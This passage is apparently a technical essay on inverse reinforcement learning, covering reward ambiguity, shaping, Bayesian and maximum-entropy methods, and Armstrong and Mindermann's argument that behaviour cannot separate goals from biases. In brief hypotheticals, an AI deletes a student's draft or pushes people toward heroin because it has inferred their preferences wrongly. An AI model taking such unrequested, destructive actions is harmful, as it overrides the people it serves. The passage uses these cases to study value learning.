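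To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and they prefer small rewards, with most entries at zero. They choose the R that maximizes the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over states, minus λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. They also cap the absolute value of each reward.

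With a cap of 1, we can work out the answer for the corridor. The gaps add up to V(5) − V(1), and the result depends on λ:

- With λ below 0.729, the door gets 1 and every other square gets −1.
- With λ between 1 and 3.439, the door gets 1 and every other square gets 0.
- With λ above 3.439, every square gets 0, which is the empty explanation that the rules were supposed to exclude.

(Between 0.729 and 1, only some of the other squares get −1.)

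These answers lead to different predictions. Suppose the door is ten steps away and the agent can also leave at the left end and go to a place where the reward is always 0. An agent that gets −1 on every square before the door will leave at the left end, while an agent that gets 0 on those squares will walk to the door.

The two rules act as a prior, although Ng and Russell call them "natural heuristics". Picking the highest-scoring reward that fits is the same as picking the most probable one under a prior proportional to e^score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the criticism that preferring large gaps requires the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Allowing only rewards for states is an even stronger prior, because it gives the step reward zero weight.

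### Rescaling and shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As with utilities, multiplying all rewards by 2 or adding 3 to each changes no decision, at least in an environment that goes on forever. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. When we add up discounted rewards along a path, each Φ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next turn. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can do nothing about that. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that any change other than shaping and rescaling can alter them, unless we assume more about the environment.

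For example, if Φ is 10 at the door and 0 elsewhere, the door reward becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for stepping onto the door and 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for waiting there. The agent receives the whole value of staying at the door when it arrives.

Watching an agent while it learns may not help identify its reward function either. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from different value estimates, based on Φ. For a broad class of policies, an observer could not tell the two learners apart by their behaviour.

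Shaping is harmless only if we carry over the whole formula. In the ring, the formula gives −10 for stepping off the door, so the agent still stops there. But the agent can't step off the door in the straight corridor, so an observer who knows only the corridor's rewards might assume that this step earns 0. The observer would then predict that the agent circles the ring forever, collecting 10 on every lap. Economists often make rewards unique by fixing the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. If the reference action is waiting, this convention selects the shaped version of the door reward.

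### When the discount factor or the environment changes

Shaping also depends on the discount factor. Let Φ be 1,000,000 on square 1 and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is −100,000 for each turn spent waiting on square 1 and −1,000,000 for leaving it. Waiting forever also totals −1,000,000 after discounting, so shaping doesn't change the agent's choice, and it walks to the door as before. If the agent's discount factor is 0.89 but the shaping reward is still calculated with 0.9, waiting forever totals about −909,000. The door is worth less than 10, which is too little to make up the difference, so the agent never leaves square 1.

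Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if shaping doesn't affect the data, then the data can't guarantee a reward that is even roughly right for any other discount factor, however close. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

A change in the environment can do as much damage. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A reward of 102 for a successful step and −908 for a slip averages 0.9 × 102 − 0.1 × 908 = 1, so a rational agent behaves as it would with a fixed reward of 1 per attempt. If steps succeed only 80 per cent of the time, the average drops to −100, and the agent stops walking.

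In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, we can choose any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that has it and still fits the original data. The result requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads. A prior that excludes such rewards removes this particular problem, but the observer then needs a reason to exclude them.

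### What experiments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers differences in how we write a reward down, such as its units and its zero point. No experiment can remove it, and it doesn't matter. Experimental unidentifiability covers rewards that agree in the environments observed so far and would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The corridor is an example. (Shaping isn't on their list of representational differences because their rewards depend only on the state.)

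In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is rewarding too, and we can use the distances to compare its reward with that of x.

If the observer can set all the transition probabilities, they can infer the reward function from a few experiments. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, which halves the list of candidates for the best state in each round. They find the worst state in the same way. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows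 only like log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 are enough.

A more realistic observer can only move walls. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. When they inferred rewards from a single maze using Ng and Russell's rules, even the best combination of maze and λ left an average error above 5 on the worst square. Their alternative is to choose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. This requires a measure over reward functions, and Amin and Singh note that any prior can serve as one.

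No series of experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including what it did. For a Bayesian observer, how strongly the behavior counts against the zero reward depends on how indifferent agents are expected to act. Suppose an agent takes four steps right, towards a door. An agent that wants to reach the door does this with probability 1. If indifferent agents toss a coin to choose each step, they do it with probability 1/16, so the zero reward quickly becomes less probable. If they habitually walk right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the steps are no evidence against the zero reward. The observer therefore needs a prior over policies as well as one over reward functions.

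### Mistakes as evidence

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian IRL, which starts from an explicit prior over reward functions and updates it on each observed action. It assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means that

P(a | s) is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The larger β is, the rarer the mistakes.

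In the straight corridor, with β = 5, these are the probabilities of stepping right instead of waiting:

| Reward | On square 1 | On square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Door reward | 97% | 99% |
| Step reward | 85% | 62% |

As the agent gets closer to the door, waiting a turn loses it more value under the door reward but less under the step reward, where fewer steps remain to be delayed. A single wait on square 4 is about 56 times as probable under the step reward, so seeing one changes the observer's odds from 4 to 1 in favour of the door reward to about 14 to 1 against it.

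The door reward and its shaped version, which gives 10 on arrival, predict the same mistakes on every square. Observing the agent therefore doesn't change the odds between them, and their posterior odds in Bayesian IRL equal their prior odds.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a different method, maximum-entropy IRL, in 2008. The observer first lists some features of a path, such as the number of turns spent at the door. The observer then picks the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the agent's average on these features, meaning the one closest to giving every path the same probability. In a deterministic environment, each path then has a probability proportional to e^(total reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. This settles which distribution to use, but the list of features still limits which goals can be inferred. For example, the method can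 only return a multiple of the door reward if the only feature is time at the door, or a multiple of the step reward if the only feature is the number of steps right.

### Every reward that fits, and how to narrow them down

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what noisy behaviour leaves open. Their agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, so it gives every action some probability (this λ has nothing to do with Ng and Russell's). Given its policy π, choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function produces π and has v as its value function:

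R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

With five states and two actions in each, a reward function consists of ten numbers. The policy gives only five independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. The five values of v can be chosen freely.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s), so the behavior of such an agent is always consistent with a reward for doing whatever it tends to do. This reward is the noisy counterpart of the utility function that makes a falling stone optimal. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit the agent's behavior. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make a similar choice, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

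They also show that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant.

The straight corridor passes this test when the two agents have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose two candidate rewards both fit both agents. Their difference must equal both w(s) − 0.9w(s′) and u(s) − 0.8u(s′) for some functions w and u. When the agent waits, s′ = s, so 0.1w(s) = 0.2u(s) and u is half of w. For a step right, s′ = s + 1, and substituting u = w/2 gives 0.5w(s) = 0.5w(s + 1). So w is the same on every square, and the candidates differ only by a constant.

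A known deadline can replace the second agent, because behaviour changes as time runs out. Another result implies that observing many noisy five-turn walks from square 1 would be enough, provided the reward doesn't change over time and we know what the agent gets at the end.

These results assume we know in advance the discount factors, the amount of noise, and that both agents want the same thing. If the two discount factors are close, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the inferred reward. No observation in the straight corridor reveals the reward for stepping past the door, which we need to know in the ring.

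*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that the inferred reward transfers, even where the data don't identify it completely, if the transition tables of the observed environments are linearly independent.

### Other kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues classified sources of data by what they leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data from one environment.

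| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour of a known form | Shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of trajectories | The same, plus rescaling and sometimes more |

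Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference between the options is. This works only if we know the exact form of the noise.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want an optimal policy for the same environment, because any reward in the first two rows will do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to games, where recovering the exact reward from one pair of policies can be impossible. Its target is instead a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result from finite state and action spaces to very general ones, so the ambiguity isn't a side effect of small examples. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly uses priors on sparsity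 and rank to single out one reward.

### Errors in the assumed model of behaviour

All these results assume the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Real people aren't Boltzmann-rational, and they tend to discount hyperbolically, preferring immediate rewards more strongly than a constant discount factor allows.

Skalse and Abate determined which errors of this kind are tolerable. If an observer assumes Boltzmann-rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real agent gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often, as many kinds of imperfect agent do. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only tolerable error is a wrong value of β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee under any error. For all the standard models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea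 of the environment also removes the guarantee.

These results are all-or-nothing, so they might make a slight error look worse than it is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It finds that very mild errors in the model can still produce very large errors in the reward.

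### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers now apply IRL to language models to find out what training has rewarded. *IR³* (2026) compares a tuned model with a baseline model and assumes that training multiplied the baseline's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, as happens under a KL penalty. The reward is then the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. To estimate it, the method mixes one response from the tuned model with several from the baseline and trains a network to pick out the tuned model's response.

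Because a whole response counts as a single action, there are no later states, and the free values v(s) reduce to one constant per prompt. The baseline has a larger effect on the inferred reward. Suppose the tuned model gives answers A and B equally often. Their inferred rewards are equal if the baseline also gave both equally often, but B's is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3, if the baseline gave A ten times as often as B. *IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy.

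*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the range of possible reward functions by treating failures as extra constraints instead of weighting all pairs of preferred and rejected responses equally. It reports provable gains in identifiability. These constraints can help distinguish between reward functions that differ on the failures, but not between those that match on all the data.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in the opposite role, to write the reward function. The model proposes rewards as code, and an evolutionary search keeps and improves the programs that best explain an expert's trajectories. The inferred rewards were accurate on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks, and agents trained on them performed well. The prior is whatever code the language model tends to write. For the straight corridor, "1 if at the door" and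 "1 if the last action was a step right" are both one-line programs that fit every walk, so the data give no reason to prefer either. However, a person can read the chosen program, see which goal it rewards, and then test the agent in a ring.

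## Inferring a reward function when the agent's rationality is unknown

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses a lot of sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality might conclude that the student likes losing sleep, but the ordinary explanation is that people underestimate how long their work will take. Assuming the wrong bias can also cause harm. If an AI system attributed the late nights to a strong preference for immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

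The observer therefore needs to know the person's biases to infer their goal from their behaviour, but usually has only that same behaviour to learn the biases from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the goal from the biases. They also argued, less conclusively, that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

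### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person follows a policy π that picks one action in each state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

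Suppose Nora drinks coffee whenever she is tired and goes without otherwise. She may like coffee when she is tired and be acting rationally, or she may want to give it up but lack the self-control. These explanations have different rewards and planners, but they predict the same behaviour.

In fact, every reward function fits Nora's behaviour with some planner. One planner that always works is the one that returns her actual policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and it is, but it shows where a prior has to enter. To learn about R from π, a Bayesian observer needs

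P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p,

which has no value until someone chooses P(p). Nora has four possible policies. If all planners are equally probable, every reward function gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4, so her behaviour doesn't change the odds between any two reward functions.

When we knew that the agent in the corridor was rational, bending the corridor into a ring let us distinguish the door reward from the step reward. If the planner is unknown, a new environment doesn't help, because for each reward, some planner would produce whatever behaviour we observe there.

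### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a robot has to act on Nora's behalf without knowing what she wants. Its regret is the highest expected total reward it could have achieved for her minus the expected total reward it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with an unreliable reward signal. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

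To prove this, let M be the worst possible regret, and suppose it occurs when some policy π′ scores M less than the best policy for a reward function R. If the robot's regret under R is less than M/2, its policy scores more than M/2 above π′. Under −R, which changes the sign of every score, the robot's policy then scores more than M/2 below π′, so its regret is more than M/2. The robot's regret is therefore at least M/2 under at least one of R and −R, and Nora's behaviour can't rule out either, since each fits it with some planner.

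For example, suppose the robot only has to decide once whether to serve coffee. If it always serves, its regret could be as high as 2, since serving might be worth −1 and not serving worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and the bound implies that no other policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that this part added little to the earlier theorem and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

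### Three degenerate pairs and a change of sign

A preference for simplicity often gets around results of this kind. Under the universal prior, for example, some search methods do better than others. But some useless explanations of Nora's behaviour are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such explanations, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Nora |
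|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for coffee when tired and for no coffee when awake, otherwise 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for coffee when tired and for no coffee when awake, otherwise 0 | She hates everything she does and always does it |

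The greedy planner's reward is the same one under which a falling stone was optimal. Suppose a robot used one of these pairs to help Nora. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it would preserve her habits, even if she wanted to change them. With the anti-greedy pair, it would keep coffee from her when she is tired and serve it when she is awake.

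Every pair of a planner p and a reward function R produces the same policy as the pair (−p, −R). Let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p produces for its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). If Nora drinks coffee because she wants to stay alert and knows how, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to fall asleep and always choosing the worst way to do it.

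### Why the degenerate pairs are among the simplest

Let K(p, R) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner-reward pair (p, R) in some programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions. Three turn a pair compatible with π into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth negates both the planner and the reward. They call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to a pair's complexity.

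The conversions should be short in ordinary programming languages. A program can produce the indifferent pair by applying the planner to the reward to get π, then defining a planner that ignores its input and returns π. The greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares actions. However, a language designed to favour the intended pair can still make c enormous.

Let k be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. In a c-reasonable language, converting that pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has a complexity between k and k + c.

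The fourth conversion adds at most c bits to the complexity of (p, R). Applying it again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits. So the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

The argument depends mostly on the definition of a c-reasonable language, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate c for any actual language. If c is large, exponentially many pairs count as "simplest", so being one of them means little. A NeurIPS reviewer complained about a similar constant in an earlier draft.

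### The explanation that people would accept

So far we know nothing about the complexity of the intended pair, which matches our judgement of what the person wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is well above the minimum. They can't prove this because they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and finding one would probably solve the whole problem. Vanessa Kosoy's work on goal-directed intelligence includes an opposing conjecture.

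Their first argument is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair has to imply that this anchoring bias exists, how strong it is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain nothing like this. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, Nora never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair she loses exactly 1 at every step.

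They also argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their values. Anyone who divides behaviour into reward and bias therefore has to make choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

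Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. Economists often infer preferences by assuming that people choose what they want, but failing at something doesn't prove that a person wanted to fail.

These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but they don't give a number of bits, and we need one to know how the prior would divide its weight.

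### From bits to odds

All compatible pairs make the same predictions, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, and a pair that is c bits simpler than another is 2ᶜ times as probable. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can therefore differ greatly in probability. If changing the signs in the intended pair adds 10 bits, the intended pair is about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite.

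A robot that considered only these two pairs would give R a probability of about 0.999 and −R about 0.001. The expected reward would be 0.998R, so the robot would maximize R. If the pairs were equally complex, the expected reward would be zero for every action. If the opposite pair were even one bit shorter, the robot would maximize −R.

Which of them is shorter depends on the language. "Pleasure minus pain" is as long as "pain minus pleasure", and a language can have equally short commands for finding a maximum and a minimum. When c is only a few bits, a small change to the language can reverse the robot's goal.

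Let d be the number of bits by which the intended pair's complexity exceeds the minimum. A degenerate pair's complexity exceeds the minimum by at most c bits, so a degenerate pair is at least 2^(d−c) times as probable as the intended pair. With c = 10 and d = 100, that is a factor of about 10²⁷. But if d = 0, the intended pair is the simplest, and with the same c it could be up to about 1,000 times as probable as a degenerate pair.

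The different conclusions therefore need different assumptions:

| Conclusion | Does c have to be small? | Does it need the conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward fits any behaviour | No | No |
| Every policy risks half of the worst regret | No | No |
| R and −R have similar probabilities | Yes | No |
| Degenerate pairs are nearly as probable as the simplest pair | Yes | No |
| Degenerate pairs are much more probable than the intended pair | It has to be well below d | Yes |

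### Could the intended pair be the simplest?

One critic of the paper accepts the construction of the degenerate pairs but rejects the arguments for the conjecture. The critic offers an alternative, the Occam sufficiency hypothesis, that the intended pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour.

The proof does not rule this out. The indifferent planner contains a program for π. If the shortest such program works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward, the indifferent pair is the intended pair plus some extra code. A search through programs from shortest to longest would then find the intended pair first.

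The critic adds that a complicated pair can still be the simplest available. Human behaviour comes from a messy brain in a varied world, so every way of generating it is complicated. It also isn't enough that the pair tells us more than the policy does, because the shortest program for something often reveals more than its output. A standard identity of algorithmic information theory helps to locate the disagreement. Up to a constant,

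K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the behaviour and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to get from that program to the pair. The conjecture is that this term is large for the intended pair, and the sufficiency hypothesis is that it is close to zero.

The critic also argues that the case against Occam's razor proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. We also get E if C is an empty void and L is the law "then E happens", or if C is the whole of E and L does nothing. Each of these degenerate explanations is only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating E. The true laws are complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity can't help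 to find the laws of physics.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts theories of physics with theories of an agent's preferences. Suppose tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could refute this theory, but that doesn't matter because it makes all the same predictions as general relativity. Preferences that predict the same behaviour, however, can have very different consequences if we build an AI to satisfy them. One commenter on the post imagines an AI that treats drinking coffee as a mistake and tries to help people drink less. Another AI might reason that people would want heroin if they tried it, and treat not trying it as the mistake.

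The critic can reply that the choice of laws does matter when we ask what would have happened under other conditions, such as whether publishing nuclear launch codes would have caused a disaster. Under the law "then E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so publishing the codes would have been harmless.

But physicists can test claims like this, at least on a smaller scale, by setting up different starting conditions and seeing what happens under the same laws. The observer sees Nora's planner applied to only one reward function. To test a theory about her planner in the same way, the observer would have to give her different goals and see how she pursued them. This seems to me the most important difference between the cases, and it suggests that the problem would be easier if we could watch the same person pursue several known goals.

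Defenders of the conjecture have also argued that if N ways of dividing up the behaviour have about the same complexity, the intended one seems to have only about a 1/N chance of being the simplest. The critic answers that the alternatives aren't a random sample, because many are modified versions of a simpler theory, and the modification makes them longer.

Another suggestion is to use what people say, but their statements are evidence about the reward only if we assume that people tend to tell the truth about what they want. Without that assumption, someone who says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now" doesn't refute the theory that they want nothing. Making that statement is an action that the policy already includes, so the indifferent planner produces it along with everything else.

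The exchange doesn't settle the size of d. The critic concedes that the shortest model of a human brain probably won't be neatly divided into a planner and a reward. It may have many components, and people will have to argue about which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on. This supports the conjecture, because each choice adds bits and a few hundred bits would be decisive.

Still, people sometimes infer motives by choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, ineffectively, and only when others are watching. We could explain each fact by a separate bias, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous, and many people would say this is what he really wants.

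### Other measures of complexity

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, which might give the degenerate pairs an unfair advantage. To find the best action, the greedy planner has to calculate the reward of every action, and each calculation runs Nora's policy once. With 100 possible actions, the pair runs the policy 100 times to make one decision.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that account for running time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither affects the indifferent pair much, because that pair runs the policy only once. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the logarithmic measure adds only about 6.6 bits with 100 actions, but the other measure could add far more. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's source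 code, so it can detect that the reward only checks for agreement with π and run π directly.

Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three original pairs. But a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the others can still meet this requirement, because we can divide the complexity between planner and reward as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that the intended pair would be simpler than such a mixture. They don't prove that the mixture is close to the minimum complexity, so this claim is weaker than their result for the original pairs.

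### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation can't establish. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. *Normative assumptions: regret* explains that such an assumption can be either a different prior over planner-reward pairs or an extra update after certain observations. The two are mathematically equivalent, although one may be easier to compute.

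In the post's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. This alone doesn't prove which gift they prefer, because they might just enjoy saying "happy" while holding a sword. But if we assume that expressions of regret reveal what people want, it follows that the person prefers the sword.

This still doesn't show that the person is rational. A completely anti-rational person who wanted the sword and wanted to hide this would fail at lying and say the same things. But if the person can also influence which gift they get, and they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, a completely anti-rational planner no longer fits. Someone could still be good at getting swords and bad at lying, but that takes a more complicated planner, and a preference for simplicity counts against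 that planner if the pattern continues through many variations of the experiment. Simplicity therefore helps once the assumption about regret is in place.

The assumption is only roughly right. People may hide their disappointment when the present is from a beloved but formal relative. If we need a long list of exceptions, we lose much of the benefit of simplicity, because it again becomes hard to tell complicated biases from real preferences. The post suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are genuine, which requires also assuming that their answers are correct.

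A normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it identifies. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a hypothetical rule that searches an agent's code for a part that turns histories into numbers and a second part that uses the first to choose actions. If the rule finds both, it returns the first part as the agent's reward function, and otherwise it returns zero. Such a rule could be short and still extract a reward function that is millions of bits long, although it would return zero for a human brain.

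The rule may be simple to a programmer yet carry a large penalty under a simplicity prior. Suppose it takes 500 bits, and the agent's code is the shortest program for its behaviour. Then the intended pair is at most about 500 bits longer than the minimum. A programmer could write a 500-bit rule in an afternoon, but without it, a simplicity prior could favour a degenerate pair by a factor of nearly 2⁵⁰⁰.

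Inspecting code is also difficult, because a variable's name may not match what it represents. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house and stays in against Bob. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice might want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and be judging it by his confidence. Staying in is the right choice in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. We could tell from her program which estimate she uses, but only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

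In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described an agent in which observations feed into knowledge, and knowledge and preferences together determine actions. Without the labels, the diagram would fit equally well with knowledge and preferences swapped. Armstrong hoped that a fairly small set of assumptions would be enough to use the vast research in psychology, which already classifies many patterns of behaviour as biases.

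### Assuming a planner

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve on standard models of behaviour. Researchers can add more detail by hand or learn the model from data.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the first approach. It assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation, in which they attend to some things and ignore others. It then fits a few parameters that describe what people tend to notice, choosing the values that make the observed actions most probable. The general form of the planner is a normative assumption, and only the parameters come from the data.

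When such a model is correct, biases can even make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a large reward lies in one of two directions, near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole wherever the reward is, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward, which reveals where it is. However, in the paper's tests, wrongly modelling a systematically biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior.

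If we assume less about the planner, we can infer less about its reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average loss from bad choices goes to zero over time, we can infer from their behaviour which action they prefer in each state, but nothing general about how they value the other actions. If we assume they are Boltzmann-rational, we can bound the error in the inferred reward.

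We can also fix the reward and infer the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work that assumes players serving in a game get a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on what the players can believe, we can then infer from their choices how they think each action affects the game. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these beliefs are part of the planner.

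### Learning the planner from several tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the planner and the rewards with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so that many tasks provide evidence about one planner. That assumption isn't enough alone, because changing the signs of the planner and all the rewards would fit every task equally well. They therefore tested two further assumptions, that the person is close to optimal and that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks.

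In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said that "the same planner" was hard to define, because a list of separate instructions for every environment could still count as one planner. In practice, the researchers used a single network and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. They built in the assumption that the agent is near-optimal by first training the network to imitate optimal agents. Filan pointed out that this works like a prior whose strength depends on details such as how long the later training lasts.

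The researchers simulated 12 kinds of agent on 14 × 14 grids, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random noise. They then measured how much of the maximum reward they could obtain by optimizing the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
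| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method recovered almost none of the reward function, but it was the best at predicting the agents' actions on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. For optimal agents, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. So a model can predict behaviour well in new environments even when its reward function is useless as a goal.

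This shows that a shared planner and a network's ordinary preference for simplicity weren't enough. It doesn't test the conjecture about Kolmogorov complexity, because gradient descent finds some pair that fits, not necessarily the simplest one. Learning the planner also reduced the amount of reward recovered. When the agents were optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent, but the network trained on known rewards recovered only 87 per cent.

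In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it can infer rewards directly from behaviour without modelling the planner. On the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, this recovered nearly all of the reward for every kind of agent. In one set of tests with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrator reached for a wrong position, in the extreme case the mirror image of the real goal. The inferred rewards still led to nearly optimal behaviour, because the network had learned from the training examples how the demonstrator's movements related to the goal.

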